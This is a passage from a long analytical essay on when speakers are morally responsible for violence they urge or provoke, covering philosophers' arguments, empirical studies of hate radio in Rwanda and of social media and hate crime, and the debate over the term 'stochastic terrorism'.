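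Corey Brettschneider and Eric Heinze argue that citizens in a democracy do not govern themselves if some proposals are off limits. But Brettschneider also wants courts to strike down laws that violate basic rights, and Howard asks why voters must be free to campaign for a law they have no authority to pass. One possible answer is that people have to argue about what the basic rights are, and that courts make mistakes. But even if the democratic argument protects a campaign for a cruel law, it does little to protect a man who urges a crowd to burn down a house, because he is asking the crowd to act without waiting for any vote.

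Seana Shiffrin's theory is the hardest for Howard to answer, as he said in 2019. She argues that people can develop as thinkers, understand one another and cooperate only if they are free to tell each other what they really think. On this view, sincere hateful opinions have as strong a claim to protection as kind ones. Her argument supports protecting "I believe they deserve to die" more than "kill them tonight", because the second is mainly an attempt to get people to act rather than a report of what the speaker thinks. A theory that protects every sincere opinion therefore leaves much incitement unprotected.

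Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it shows only that others must not stop the speaker, not that the speaker is innocent. Jeremy Waldron argued in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) that people often have a right to act badly. For example, a lottery winner who spends the whole prize on racehorses and champagne, and refuses to give anything to a desperate charity, acts wrongly, but nobody may stop them.

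The philosopher Matthew Kramer, one of Howard's most determined opponents, can accept much the same view of bigots, because his dispute with Howard is about what the state may do. Kramer (2024), in *Hate-Speech Bans are at Odds with Central Principles of Liberalism*, argues that the state may restrict speech only if it amounts to serious wrongdoing of a kind that does not depend on communication. In an earlier book he called bigots' speeches "execrable chirps", which a well-run society can treat with contempt because it has taught its citizens to resist them. That contempt makes sense only if the speakers deserve it. Howard answers that a state that has failed to teach its citizens to resist such speech should still prevent the resulting harm.

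### When urging violence is justified

Howard's duty covers only wrongful violence, and not all violence is wrongful. At the end of 1941, Abba Kovner wrote a manifesto that called on the Jews of the Vilna ghetto to resist the Germans, who were murdering them. He clearly did nothing wrong. If people may use force to defend themselves against a genocidal regime, someone who urges them to do so is only asking them to do what they may do anyway.

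A speaker may urge only the force that the listeners themselves have a right to use. In a village that a militia is about to attack, one speaker might urge the villagers to shoot the militiamen on the road, while another urges them to kill everybody who belongs to the militia's ethnic group, including families in the next valley. The regime's crimes are equally real in both cases, but the second speaker is calling for murder. A speaker who asks only for defence may also be at fault if he knows that his listeners will go on to attack the families.

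Speakers also have duties to the people they urge to fight. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the American-funded station Radio Free Europe broadcast encouragement to the rebels, and at least one programme suggested that Western help might come. None came, and Soviet troops crushed the uprising. The Hungarians had good reason to resist an occupying army, so the violence was not clearly wrongful. If the broadcasters were at fault, it was for endangering their own listeners, who were risking their lives partly in the false hope of Western help.

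### Provoking is not urging

Salman Rushdie's opponents killed people after he published *The Satanic Verses*. Even if he did not expect this in 1988, anybody could have predicted more violence by 1992, when a paperback edition came out. One statement of the duty in Howard's 2018 essay covers speech that risks "inspiring others" to harm innocent people, and a loose reading might include the novel. The narrower wording in Howard's book, about "promoting" harm, does not include it, because Rushdie neither sought violence nor justified it.

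Why should that matter so much to people who are in danger either way? Suppose two publishers each correctly warn a novelist that about five people will die if the novelist's book appears. One novel makes the murder of apostates look noble, and its admirers will do the killing. The other mocks a prophet, and the killers will be people who hate the book. The first author can hardly complain about the killers, because they will be acting on what the novel recommends. The second author can condemn her book's killers without contradicting herself, because they will be acting against what she wants. They also wrong her by making her book the occasion for murder.

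This explains why we feel differently about the two authors, but not why one of them should give less weight to five deaths. The better reason is what each would have to give up. A novelist with a duty not to recommend murder gives up only the recommendation, but a duty not to write anything that might drive somebody to murder has no fixed limits, because it would cover whatever violent people objected to, and they could extend it by making more threats. Lawyers call the power this would give violent people over speech a heckler's veto. After the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, some American colleges limited speech in the name of security. Wilson (2026), in *Campus Censorship in the Name of Safety Actually Endangers Safety*, argues that silencing people who receive threats encourages more threats and more violence. If he is right, giving in to threats does not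 even make people safer in the long run.

In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King admitted that his demonstrations were meant to create tension, but wrote that blaming them for other people's violence was like blaming a robbery victim for having money. The comparison leaves out bystanders, who may suffer for a protest they did not join. But it correctly reflects that King told his followers not to use violence and that his opponents attacked them. That is a sounder reason to clear him of blame than Gewirth's principle of the intervening action.

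Speakers can be at fault for provoking violence even if they did not call for it. Terry Jones did not urge the Afghan mob to kill anyone, but Rossi is right that almost everybody blames him. Howard holds that people who respond to extremists have a duty not to inflame them by answering clumsily, because this further endangers the people they are trying to help. Similar reasoning counts against Jones, who put strangers at serious risk. American officials had publicly warned him in 2010 that burning Qurans would endanger people, and he could have condemned Islam in a sermon instead. Rushdie, by contrast, could not have written his novel without the passages that gave offence.

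Someone who thinks that burning a holy book is an important form of protest will judge Jones more kindly, and will object that blaming him restores the heckler's veto. The objection has some force, because the judgment depends on the value of the burning. But even those who blame Jones can treat him as less guilty than a preacher who told the mob to kill. That would no longer hold if Jones had wanted the killings, for instance to discredit Muslims, because he would then have been using the mob much as Stringer used Omar.

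### If nobody acts

The two men gave identical speeches, but rain sent one crowd home and the other crowd killed a man. Their case raises a problem that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named "moral luck" in 1976. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver's car swerves onto the pavement. If somebody is standing there, he kills them, and others will judge him far more severely than if the pavement had been empty. Yet he has no control over whether anybody is there, and it is hard to see how rain or an empty pavement could make anybody a better person.

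Michael Zimmerman, who distinguished full from sole responsibility, also distinguished how much a person is to blame from how many things he is to blame for. On this view, a speaker whose crowd kills someone is to blame for a death as well as a speech, but he is no more blameworthy than a speaker whose crowd was rained on and killed no one. This fits Howard's theory, on which a speaker breaches a duty not to endanger others when he speaks, whatever happens afterwards.

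The death still makes some difference. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think something was wrong with the driver if he felt no worse about it than a bystander. The speaker whose crowd killed a man has to face the man's family, and he probably owes them an apology and whatever help he can give, while the luckier speaker has no such obligation. None of this means that the two speakers differed in their characters or their choices.

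A killing also makes the danger of the speech look obvious in hindsight. Sometimes the death is evidence that the crowd was more violent than it seemed, but a speaker's fault depends on what he could have known beforehand. If he had given the speech ten times to similar crowds and everyone had gone home quietly, he would have had some reason to expect the same again.

Luck can affect whether a speaker endangers anyone, as well as whether anyone is harmed. Suppose a man urges what he takes to be a lynch mob to hang a prisoner, but the mob consists of actors rehearsing a film. Nobody was ever in danger, so he has not breached Howard's duty not to endanger people. Yet he is about as wicked as if the mob had been real. That duty therefore cannot fully explain a speaker's fault, because trying to get someone killed is wrong even when there is no chance of success.

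The view that results do not affect the degree of blame is also easier to apply. According to Eurozine's *When is speech dangerous*, it is extremely difficult, and often impossible, to tell how far a single speech changed anybody's behaviour, even in the clearest cases of incitement. If speakers became more blameworthy whenever their words led to an attack, we would often have to guess how guilty they were. We can usually find out more about what a speaker knew, how careful he was and whom he was talking to.

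## What is known about how far words cause violence?

Howard's argument depends on the assumption that urging violence makes it more likely, which is hard to test. People choose what they listen to, so a hateful radio station's listeners may have been more violent than their neighbours before they tuned in. Speakers also choose where to speak, and a terrorist attack can set off both angry speeches and assaults that would have happened without the speeches. Researchers therefore look for accidents, such as a hill that blocked a radio signal, that exposed some people to certain words but not others who were otherwise very similar.

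### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu hardliners had set up the year before, urged its listeners to take part, and an international tribunal later convicted its founders.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses Rwanda's hills to estimate how the radio station RTLM affected violence. RTLM had two transmitters, and whether a village could receive them depended partly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated reception for 1,065 villages and compared villages within the same commune, an administrative district, after adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured violence by the number of people in each village whom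 local courts later prosecuted for taking part in it.

Villages with full reception had 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than villages with none. Few villages had full reception, though, and a more typical difference in coverage (one standard deviation) was associated with 12 to 13 per cent more prosecutions. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, made no detectable difference, so the effect does not seem to come simply from having a radio signal.

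Nationwide, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 of some 510,000 prosecutions, or roughly 10 per cent, to RTLM. The share was 6.5 per cent for ordinary civilians and 29 per cent for militia members. Most of the militia effect came from reception in neighbouring villages, which suggests that men who heard the broadcasts recruited or led others who had not. He also estimated that RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, but he called the assumption behind this figure speculative because there are no reliable village-level data on deaths.

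The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the popular image of a "radio machete" in 2007. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of that work, compares the dates on which killing began in different regions with four possible maps of RTLM's range, none of which fits well. The most inflammatory broadcasts that survive date from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered the question said the radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them face to face.

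The convicts Straus interviewed may have lied, and people are often wrong about what moved them. But his findings are closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's than they look. Fifteen per cent of his respondents said that radio had led them to take part, a larger share than Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. If the broadcasts mainly stirred up a few local leaders, the men those leaders recruited could truthfully say that radio had nothing to do with it. Straus concluded that radio had spurred some hardliners to act and shown everyone else who was in charge, so its effect was marginal but real. He kept to that view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

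Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objected that whether a village could receive the station's signal is a poor measure of who was listening. Danning worked for an American free-speech organisation, but the objection holds regardless. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and in neighbours' houses, and many of them farmed hillsides where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard.

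Danning also tested whether radio reception helped to predict which of two villages would have more prosecutions. Yanagizawa-Drott's full model picked the right village 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent when radio reception was left out. This is weaker evidence against an effect of radio than it seems, because a factor that accounts for a tenth of the participants can easily make little difference to predictions when other causes are larger. Random errors in measuring who was listening would normally make the estimated effect too small. Measurement errors are a more serious problem if they were systematic, for instance because people in certain kinds of terrain tended to live in the valley bottoms.

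Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024), in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, re-examined the question using new data on coverage and what they describe as more accurate measures of participation. They found no significant association between RTLM's coverage and how many people took part. They did find that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas the station reached, and they suggest that it helped to create the critical mass that began the killing there. Their result leaves Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10 per cent in doubt, though it does not rule out a smaller effect. Even if the station changed only the timing, more people may have died as a result, since people in places where the killing started later had more time to escape.

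### Facebook and Twitter

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) examined whether hostility to them on Facebook led to attacks. Two organisations that campaign for refugees and against racism had recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents by early 2017. Two-thirds were property damage, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 arsons. Müller and Schwarz assigned the incidents to 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks.

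The researchers measured hostility each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They estimated how many people in each municipality might see such posts by counting the page's local users. Because those users might live in xenophobic places, the researchers also counted local users of the Facebook page for Nutella, a chocolate spread with fans everywhere. By either measure, attacks rose most in municipalities with many Facebook users, in weeks when the AfD's page had many posts about refugees.

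Those municipalities could still have differed in some other way, so Müller and Schwarz looked at what happened when people lost access. Facebook had major outages across Germany in about nine of the 111 weeks, and there were also hundreds of severe local internet outages. During these outages, places with many Facebook users no longer had a larger rise in attacks when posts about refugees surged. The link between posts and attacks also weakened in weeks when the European football championship, the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election dominated the news.

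An outage blocks hateful posts, but it also takes away one way for attackers to find one another and arrange a meeting. The test therefore shows how much Facebook contributed, but not how much of that was persuasion. A local internet failure might also keep an act of vandalism off the list of incidents, although nearly half of those listed came from official answers to questions in parliament. Müller and Schwarz think that social media spreads existing hostility and pushes some people into violence, not that it creates hatred out of nothing. In the published version, Müller and Schwarz (2021) add that right-wing posts had a narrower focus and more loaded language than news reports.

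In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz (2023) studied the United States using a different accident, the way Twitter first spread. Twitter became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in 2007, and the home counties of people who joined there still had more users years later. Müller and Schwarz used this head start to isolate differences in Twitter use that were unrelated to attitudes to Muslims. They found that counties with more Twitter use had a considerably larger rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, which published the article, there was no such link before 2015. The method would still mislead if those counties had other features, such as younger residents, that began to affect hate crime only when Trump ran for president.

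Müller and Schwarz also found that hate crimes increased in the days after Trump tweeted about Muslims. Since a news event could have prompted both the tweets and the crimes, they used the days he played golf, when he tweeted about Muslims more often for reasons unrelated to the news.

The size of the effect is less clear than its direction. The American Economic Association's summary gives an increase of 7 per cent a year in anti-Muslim hate crimes for a typical difference in Twitter use (again one standard deviation). Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, repeated the calculations and confirmed the main findings, but put the increase at 32 per cent. The two figures may express the same result in different ways, since one is an annual rate. Repeating the calculations can reveal mistakes in them, but it cannot show that the South by Southwest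 comparison was fair.

### Trump's rallies

In 2019, newspapers and politicians repeated a claim that Trump's 2016 campaign rallies had increased hate incidents by 226 per cent. It came from the political scientists Ayal Feinberg, Regina Branton and Valerie Martinez-Ebers, who had compared counties that hosted a rally with counties that did not. Reason's *Did Trump's 2016 Rallies Trigger a 226% Increase in Local Hate Crimes?* (2019) pointed out that the researchers had counted only antisemitic incidents, many of which were not crimes. The fact-checking site PolitiFact noted that even a rise from one hate crime to three is an increase of 200 per cent.

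Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton, then doctoral students in economics at Harvard, found a more basic problem. In Reason's *No, Trump Rallies Didn't Increase Hate Crimes by 226 Percent*, they explained that they had rebuilt the data and got nearly the same headline result, but that the same method made Hillary Clinton's rallies appear to increase hate incidents even more.

The explanation was that counties with more people tended to have both more rallies and more reported incidents. Orange County, California, with more than three million people, had two Trump rallies and five reported incidents, while Orange County, Indiana, with about 20,000, had neither. When Lilley and Wheaton adjusted for population, the apparent effect of Trump's rallies was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This discredited the 226 per cent figure but did not justify the headline's flat denial, because a modest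 effect would be hard to detect in such small numbers. In *The Trump Effect*, Feinberg, Branton and Martinez-Ebers still contend that the rallies increased reported incidents by making white Americans feel threatened and by justifying violence.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania largely avoided the population problem by comparing different days in the same cities. WHYY's *Where Trump appeared in 2016, assaults followed, Penn researchers say* reports that they used police records from cities of at least 200,000 people, covering 31 Trump rallies and 38 Clinton rallies. Cities recorded an average of 2.3 more assaults than usual on the day of a Trump rally, and no increase on the day of a Clinton rally. But the count covers all assaults in the city, including fights between supporters and protesters outside the hall, and a rally can lead to such fights by bringing hostile people together,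 whatever the candidate says.

### An experiment with violent metaphors

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding at random who hears what. The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe did this in three experiments before the 2010 US midterm elections, two of them with nationally representative samples ("Fueling the Fire", 2014). Participants saw the same political advertisements with either mildly violent metaphors, such as politicians promising to "fight" for something, or neutral words. Kalmoe then asked whether they agreed with statements in favour of violence against political leaders. The metaphors substantially increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults.

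Kalmoe assigned the versions at random, so the difference cannot be due to what people had chosen to watch. But he measured opinions minutes after a short advertisement, and very few people who endorse violence in a survey ever attack anyone. Sean Westwood and his colleagues argued in 2022 that surveys greatly overstate Americans' support for political violence because of careless answers and vague questions. Careless answers should be about equally common in both of Kalmoe's groups, so they do not explain the difference, but they are a reason not to use survey answers to predict violence.

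### Listeners who are already half willing

Kalmoe's metaphors affected aggressive people most, and other researchers have found similar patterns. Danning reports that Maja Adena and her colleagues found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in parts of Germany with a history of strong antisemitism, but reduced them where antisemitism had been weak. Another team found that broadband internet increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas with higher levels of racism.

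In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), the British political theorist Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that speech matters to many people who take part in mass killing because it makes the violence seem legitimate, often as self-defence. These people have ordinary motives such as fear, ambition or pressure from friends, and they can accept such a justification without feeling much hatred. He rejects both the idea that propaganda turns ordinary people into fanatics and the idea that ideology is only a pretext.

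Much of RTLM's output fits this description. In an analysis of its recordings cited by Yanagizawa-Drott, Mary Kimani found that the most common inflammatory statements were reports of atrocities by Tutsi rebels, allegations that Tutsis were part of a conspiracy, and claims that the rebels wanted power over the Hutu. The station also made clear that the authorities would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis. One killer told an interviewer that what he and others had cared about was the sheet metal, cattle and windows they could take. Someone with that motive could kill his neighbours without learning to hate them, but he may have needed to hear that robbing and killing them was permitted.

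If Leader Maynard is right, words may make a difference even when an attacker was already inclined to violence, by turning the inclination into an act. The theory is hard to test because killers have an obvious reason to repeat official justifications afterwards, whether or not they believed them at the time. Straus found that RTLM's listeners held more racist views than other perpetrators, but he could not tell whether the station had taught them those views or attracted people who already held them.

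### From an average to one attacker

Suppose that 100 people commit attacks in a district where a hateful radio station is on the air, and that there would have been 90 attackers without the station. The station has added ten attackers overall. If it deterred no one, ten of the hundred attacked because of it, but we cannot tell from the totals which ten. If it did deter some people, as Nazi radio seems to have done in places, it must have drawn in more than ten, and we cannot tell how many. The station may also have led some people who would have attacked anyway to do so sooner or choose a different target. So even if an estimate such as Yanagizawa-Drott's is correct, it can remain unclear whether the radio influenced any particular defendant.

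A single speech is harder to study than a radio station because attacks are rare. Suppose a million people hear a speech, and on average one of them would have committed a serious attack in the following year anyway. If the speech doubles the risk, the expected number of attacks rises from one to two. But even without the speech, two or more attacks would occur by chance in about one year out of four, so nobody could detect the speech's effect by counting attacks.

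Averages across places can also hide large differences. A broadcast might have no effect in nine villages and a large one in the tenth, where a local leader was waiting for a signal. Straus claimed that radio mattered in particular circumstances, and an average effect across villages cannot refute that. A 2011 post on the political science site Good Authority made this point about an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper.

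Results from one setting may not carry over to another. RTLM spoke for a government whose forces killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide, so its broadcasts conveyed threats and promises as well as opinions. A newspaper columnist in a peaceful country can't offer anyone impunity. Kalmoe's experiments took place in a peaceful country, but they measured opinions instead of attacks. Researchers cannot ethically expose people at random to speech they expect to cause violence, so they have to use several imperfect methods and see whether the results agree.

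Details of a particular attack are better evidence of what caused it than any average. In and around the capital, Kigali, RTLM sometimes broadcast the names and whereabouts of individuals, and even the licence plates of people trying to flee, and some of them were then attacked. This match between the people the station identified and the people attacked is much stronger evidence than a general rise in violence. Straus counted about ten instances in the tribunal's judgment and accepted a direct link. Even then, he wrote, we may not know whether the attacks would have happened without the broadcasts.

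## Who answers for an attack that nobody called for?

RTLM's announcers sometimes told their listeners which car to stop. Most hostile public speech is far less specific. Suppose a broadcaster spends a year saying that a charity is destroying the country, and a viewer sets out to shoot its staff. The broadcaster never called for violence, had never heard of the viewer and was one of many people saying similar things. Since 2011 some commentators have called this "stochastic terrorism". Others think the phrase is used to blame political opponents for crimes they had nothing to do with.

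"Stochastic" is a statistical term for something random in its details but regular overall. For example, forecasters can be fairly sure that certain storms will produce a tornado, but they cannot say exactly where.

### How the label moved from attackers to speakers

Scholars usually trace the phrase "stochastic terrorism" to a 2002 paper by Gordon Woo, a risk analyst. Angove (2024) notes in *Stochastic terrorism* that Woo used it only in passing and did not clearly define it. In risk models like Woo's, the randomness lies in which attackers will strike and when, because nobody can predict either.

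An anonymous blogger called G2Geek gave "stochastic terrorism" its present meaning in January 2011, on the left-wing site Daily Kos. G2Geek defined it as the use of mass communications to stir up lone attackers to violence that is "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". The terrorist is now the speaker rather than the attacker. G2Geek drew parallels between Osama bin Laden and three Fox News presenters, Glenn Beck, Bill O'Reilly and Sean Hannity.

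*Stochastic Terrorism G2Geek replies* (G2Geek, 2014) defends the idea with an invented case. An al-Qaeda spokesman emails a thousand followers a link to a video that tells each viewer to kill one person. Three hundred watch it, and thirty of them each commit a murder without knowing about the others. G2Geek then changes the case so that the spokesman posts the video publicly, 300,000 people see it, and, on legal advice, he says only that it is a duty to "destroy the infidels, one at a time". Finally, an American radio or television host takes his place, and there are about a dozen killings instead of thirty.

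The first two changes do not make the spokesman less guilty, because he still wants the murders. The last one matters more than G2Geek admits, because the host may want nothing except viewers. Any audience of millions will include a few killers, whatever the programme is about. The example shows that a speaker can hide a murderous intention behind vague words, but not that everyone who uses such words has one.

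G2Geek's revised definition covers only the "deliberate or reckless" use of mass communications, and a host can be reckless without wanting violence. G2Geek's example is Beck. In 2010 Byron Williams set out to kill people at the Tides Foundation, a progressive charity, and the American Civil Liberties Union, but got into a shootout with the California highway police on the way. Beck had attacked Tides on air 29 times in 18 months, and Williams called him his "schoolteacher". G2Geek adds that Beck already had a warning, because another of his fans had killed three Pittsburgh police officers the year before. An earlier attack inspired by the programme would help show recklessness, but being a fan is weak evidence that the programme led to the Pittsburgh shooting. The evidence that it influenced Williams is much stronger, because he named Beck and chose a target that Beck had singled out.

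The phrase soon spread beyond broadcasters like Beck. Dictionary.com reported that searches for it rose by 63,389 per cent after a mass shooting in Texas in 2019. A definition in Popula's *Four notes on stochastic terrorism* (2019) again applied it to the attack itself, "an unanticipated act of terror committed by a seemingly random individual".

In *Stochastic Terrorism* (2021), Molly Amman, formerly of the FBI, and the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy kept the focus on speakers. In their model, an originator makes a hostile statement, amplifiers repeat it, and receivers take it in, one of whom may attack. The amplifiers are a useful addition, since someone who reposts a remark to millions may do more damage than the person who first made it. But the model is loose about fault. According to Angove, it allows the speaker's intent to range from "unwitting naivete" to a full hope of violence.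 A naive speaker and a plotter then share the serious label of "terrorist".

### Angove's test of falsehood

Angove's main example of what can go wrong is the case of Floyd Corkins, a gay rights activist who tried to carry out a mass shooting at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, in 2012. Corkins had found the group on a list of anti-gay organisations compiled by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremists. The criminologists Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij discuss his case, along with Williams's, as stochastic terrorism. Angove objects that if the Center's description was accurate, treating it as stochastic terrorism would mean that nobody could call a hateful organisation hateful without risking becoming a terrorist.

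Angove would count an attack as stochastic terrorism only if what inspired it included "false or misleading demonisation" of the target. He compares activists who truthfully accuse factory owners of exploiting workers with activists who tell a frightened audience that the owners have beheaded workers, or are animals. Only an attack inspired by the second group could qualify. He emphasises dehumanising language, which is always false because its targets are human. He thinks Donald Trump's false claim that Democrats had stolen the election, made in his speech before the storming of the Capitol on 6 January 2021, mattered more than the words most people noticed, "fight like hell".

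That seems right as an account of what moves listeners, since a person who believes that an election has been stolen has a reason to do something drastic. It works less well as a test of fault. Angove says in passing that he does not mean falsehoods uttered by mistake, so his test depends on the speaker's state of mind, which he had tried to leave out. A true statement can also be wrong to make, as with the landlord's address. And the Family Research Council would say that the Center's description of it was false, so the two sides would still disagree about whether the test was met. Angove accepts that his definition would be hard to apply and says that his aims are mainly theoretical.

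Angove also warns that blaming a single demagogue can hide everything else that made an attack possible, so he prefers the term "stochastic violence". The gunman who killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 named no speaker as his inspiration in the way that Williams had named Beck. He believed in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are using migration to replace white populations. Politicians, authors and television hosts in several countries had promoted it. Angove's account makes such an attack easier to understand, but does little to establish what any one of these promoters has to answer for.

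### The case against the concept

The American essayist Scott Alexander (2026) thinks that listing the uses of "stochastic terrorism" side by side is enough to discredit the phrase. The eight examples in his *Against "Stochastic Terrorism"* include these four. Nativists spread fear of Muslim immigrants, and racists shoot people in mosques. Trump's opponents say he will destroy democracy, and people try to assassinate him. Socialists call health insurers greedy, and Luigi Mangione kills an insurance executive. The anti-abortion movement calls abortion murder, and activists kill doctors. Almost nobody wants to forbid criticism of all these targets, so Alexander concludes that people mostly use the phrase opportunistically. The complaint also comes from the left. Vogel (2024) quotes Ben Burgis, a writer for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, as saying he had never seen anyone apply the theory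 consistently.

Alexander's list shows that raising the risk of violence is not enough to make a speaker guilty, but some speakers in its eight groups could still be guilty on other grounds. One can consistently excuse a careful critic of insurers and blame a careless one, even if both made an attack more likely. Alexander calls attempts to tell the cases apart a "fig-leaf". That may be true of most partisans' attempts, but a standard can exist even if people apply it unfairly.

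The objection that nothing could count against the theory is harder to answer. If an attack follows a hostile speech, supporters can say they predicted it, and if none follows, they can say the lone wolf has not acted yet. Dale, in *Stochastic Fantastic*, complains that the theory can make rhetoric count as terrorism even when no violence follows. City Journal's *The Stochastic Terror Lie* insists that "statistical abstraction is not a substitute for evidence". Researchers can test a claim about risk, but only if they specify whose speech is supposed to increase attacks, against whom, and compared with what. Müller and Schwarz did this for Facebook posts about refugees, but people who use the phrase "stochastic terrorism" on the evening of a shooting hardly ever do.

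After a 2022 shooting at a gay club in Colorado Springs, a journalist wrote of a "direct correlation" between online criticism of gender theory and violent extremists. The suspect's lawyers then said their client was non-binary, which the New York Sun's *What is 'Stochastic Terrorism' and Why It Worries Free Speech Advocates* presented as awkward for the claimed link. One shooting cannot establish a correlation, but the lawyers' statement did not refute the claim either, and the attacker later pleaded guilty to federal hate crimes. Neither the shooting nor the suspect's identity showed what the suspect had been reading.

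### Sarah Palin's map

G2Geek's post followed a shooting in Tucson, Arizona, on 8 January 2011. Jared Loughner killed six people at a public meeting, including a nine-year-old girl, and shot the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in the head. The year before, the political action committee of Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, had published a map marking Giffords's district and 19 others with crosshairs. Giffords said at the time that people who do this "have got to realise there are consequences to that action". Press reports from 2011, reposted by a reader on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describe a fierce debate over whether such rhetoric was to blame. Palin distanced herself from the shooting and denied that the symbols were gunsights. Within five days, Evilletimes' *Stochastic Terrorism* (2011) had applied the new phrase to Tucson and compared the shooting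 with Becket's murder.

The comparison was poor because Henry II's knights had heard him rage, but nobody found evidence that Loughner had ever seen the map. Investigators found a letter thanking him for attending one of Giffords's events in 2007, long before the map existed. A court at first found him mentally unfit for trial, and he pleaded guilty after treatment. Even so, *The New York Times* wrote in a 2017 editorial that the link to political incitement was clear, and then had to correct the editorial. Palin sued the paper and lost before two juries.

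None of this settles whether the map was irresponsible when Palin's committee published it.

### The dispute over Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as he debated students at a university in Utah. That evening Trump said that rhetoric comparing people like Kirk to Nazis was "directly responsible" for terrorism in the country. Trump's critics had long made the same argument against him. An article excerpted by beSpacific recalls that *Rolling Stone* applied G2Geek's idea to him in 2016, after he joked that "Second Amendment people" might do something about Hillary Clinton.

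Four days after Charlie Kirk was killed, Malik (2025) pointed out in *Charlie Kirk, Political Violence and the Culture Wars* that people still knew little about the alleged assassin. Prosecutors later quoted a message in which the accused man said he had had enough of Kirk's "hatred". Someone could write that after listening to Kirk's critics, but could equally write it after listening only to Kirk.

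Reason (2025) listed recent attacks on both left-wing and right-wing targets but criticised people on the left who made light of political violence. This accusation differs from Trump's, because a joke about Kirk's death cannot have caused it, though it might encourage the next attacker. A website whose name implied that certain people were responsible for Kirk's murder published information about them. A threat analyst told CNN, in a passage quoted by Butterflies and Wheels, that it could be reasonable to see "some intent to incite harassment" in the site. Alexander suggests, half-jokingly, that accusing people of stochastic terrorism is itself stochastic terrorism, because Americans think killing terrorists is justified.

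Alexander found the same problem in the word "fascist". In autumn 2025 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, called Trump's adviser Stephen Miller a fascist. Miller, who had called others fascists, said that this put a target on him. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), an audio version of Alexander's blog, lists three claims that cannot all be true: that many Americans are fascists, that fascists are acceptable targets for violence, and that political violence in America is currently wrong. Anyone who wants to keep using the word while condemning violence has to reject the second claim, and a speaker worried about his audience could tell them that he rejects it.

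### Blaming only open endorsement of violence

The blogger elevin11, in *Dismantling "Stochastic Terrorism"*, agrees with Alexander that the concept is broken when people use it to trace isolated crimes back to mainstream debate, but argues that people who openly endorse violence, or imply that a group has no right to exist safely, create a "permission structure" for attacks. In elevin11's view, the state should leave these people alone unless their speech meets the strict American test for incitement. Employers, universities and acquaintances should shun them, more severely if they profit from what they say, and take them back if they apologise and repair the harm. To avoid a witch hunt, elevin11 says, accusers should rely on explicit statements and ignore supposed hidden meanings.

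This would end many of the disputes over blame, but it would also excuse most of the speakers G2Geek had in mind, who never said anything so explicit. Under the essay's proposal, people would also lose standing if they didn't condemn close associates who break the taboo, which fits badly with judging individuals by their own words. Duck of Minerva's *On religious dialogue and "stochastic terrorism"* (2026), written after attacks on Jews in New York, recommends dialogue about inflammatory rhetoric instead of bans.

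### Three extra attacks in thirteen

Suppose a minority has long suffered about ten attacks a year, and the number rises to 13 during a year-long campaign of hostile speech. If attacks occur independently, chance alone would produce 13 or more in about one year out of five, so the rise may be due to chance. Now suppose better evidence, perhaps from towns the campaign did not reach, shows that the campaign caused three extra attacks and prevented none. If nothing is known about the individual attackers, the chance that a given attack would not have happened without the campaign is 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent.

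Each of the 13 victims would therefore probably have been attacked anyway, although the campaign did cause three attacks. The campaign would be the more likely explanation of any given attack only if it had more than doubled the number of attacks, from ten to over 20. Details about an attacker can change the odds sharply. Williams's remarks about Beck would raise the chance that the campaign caused his attack well above 23 per cent, and a grudge as old as Loughner's would lower it.

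### One speaker among thirty

If thirty equally influential people took part in the campaign, and each extra attack was due to exactly one of them, the chance that a particular speaker made the difference to a particular attack is a thirtieth of 23 per cent, or about 1 in 130. That is too low for anyone to hold the speaker responsible for a killing.

Equal division is only one possibility, though. Perhaps each extra attacker would have acted after hearing any twenty of the thirty speakers. Then the attacks would have happened even if any one speaker had stayed silent. Or perhaps each attacker needed to hear all thirty. Then all three extra attacks depended on every speaker, and the chance for each speaker is the full 23 per cent. We cannot tell from attack figures alone which of these is right.

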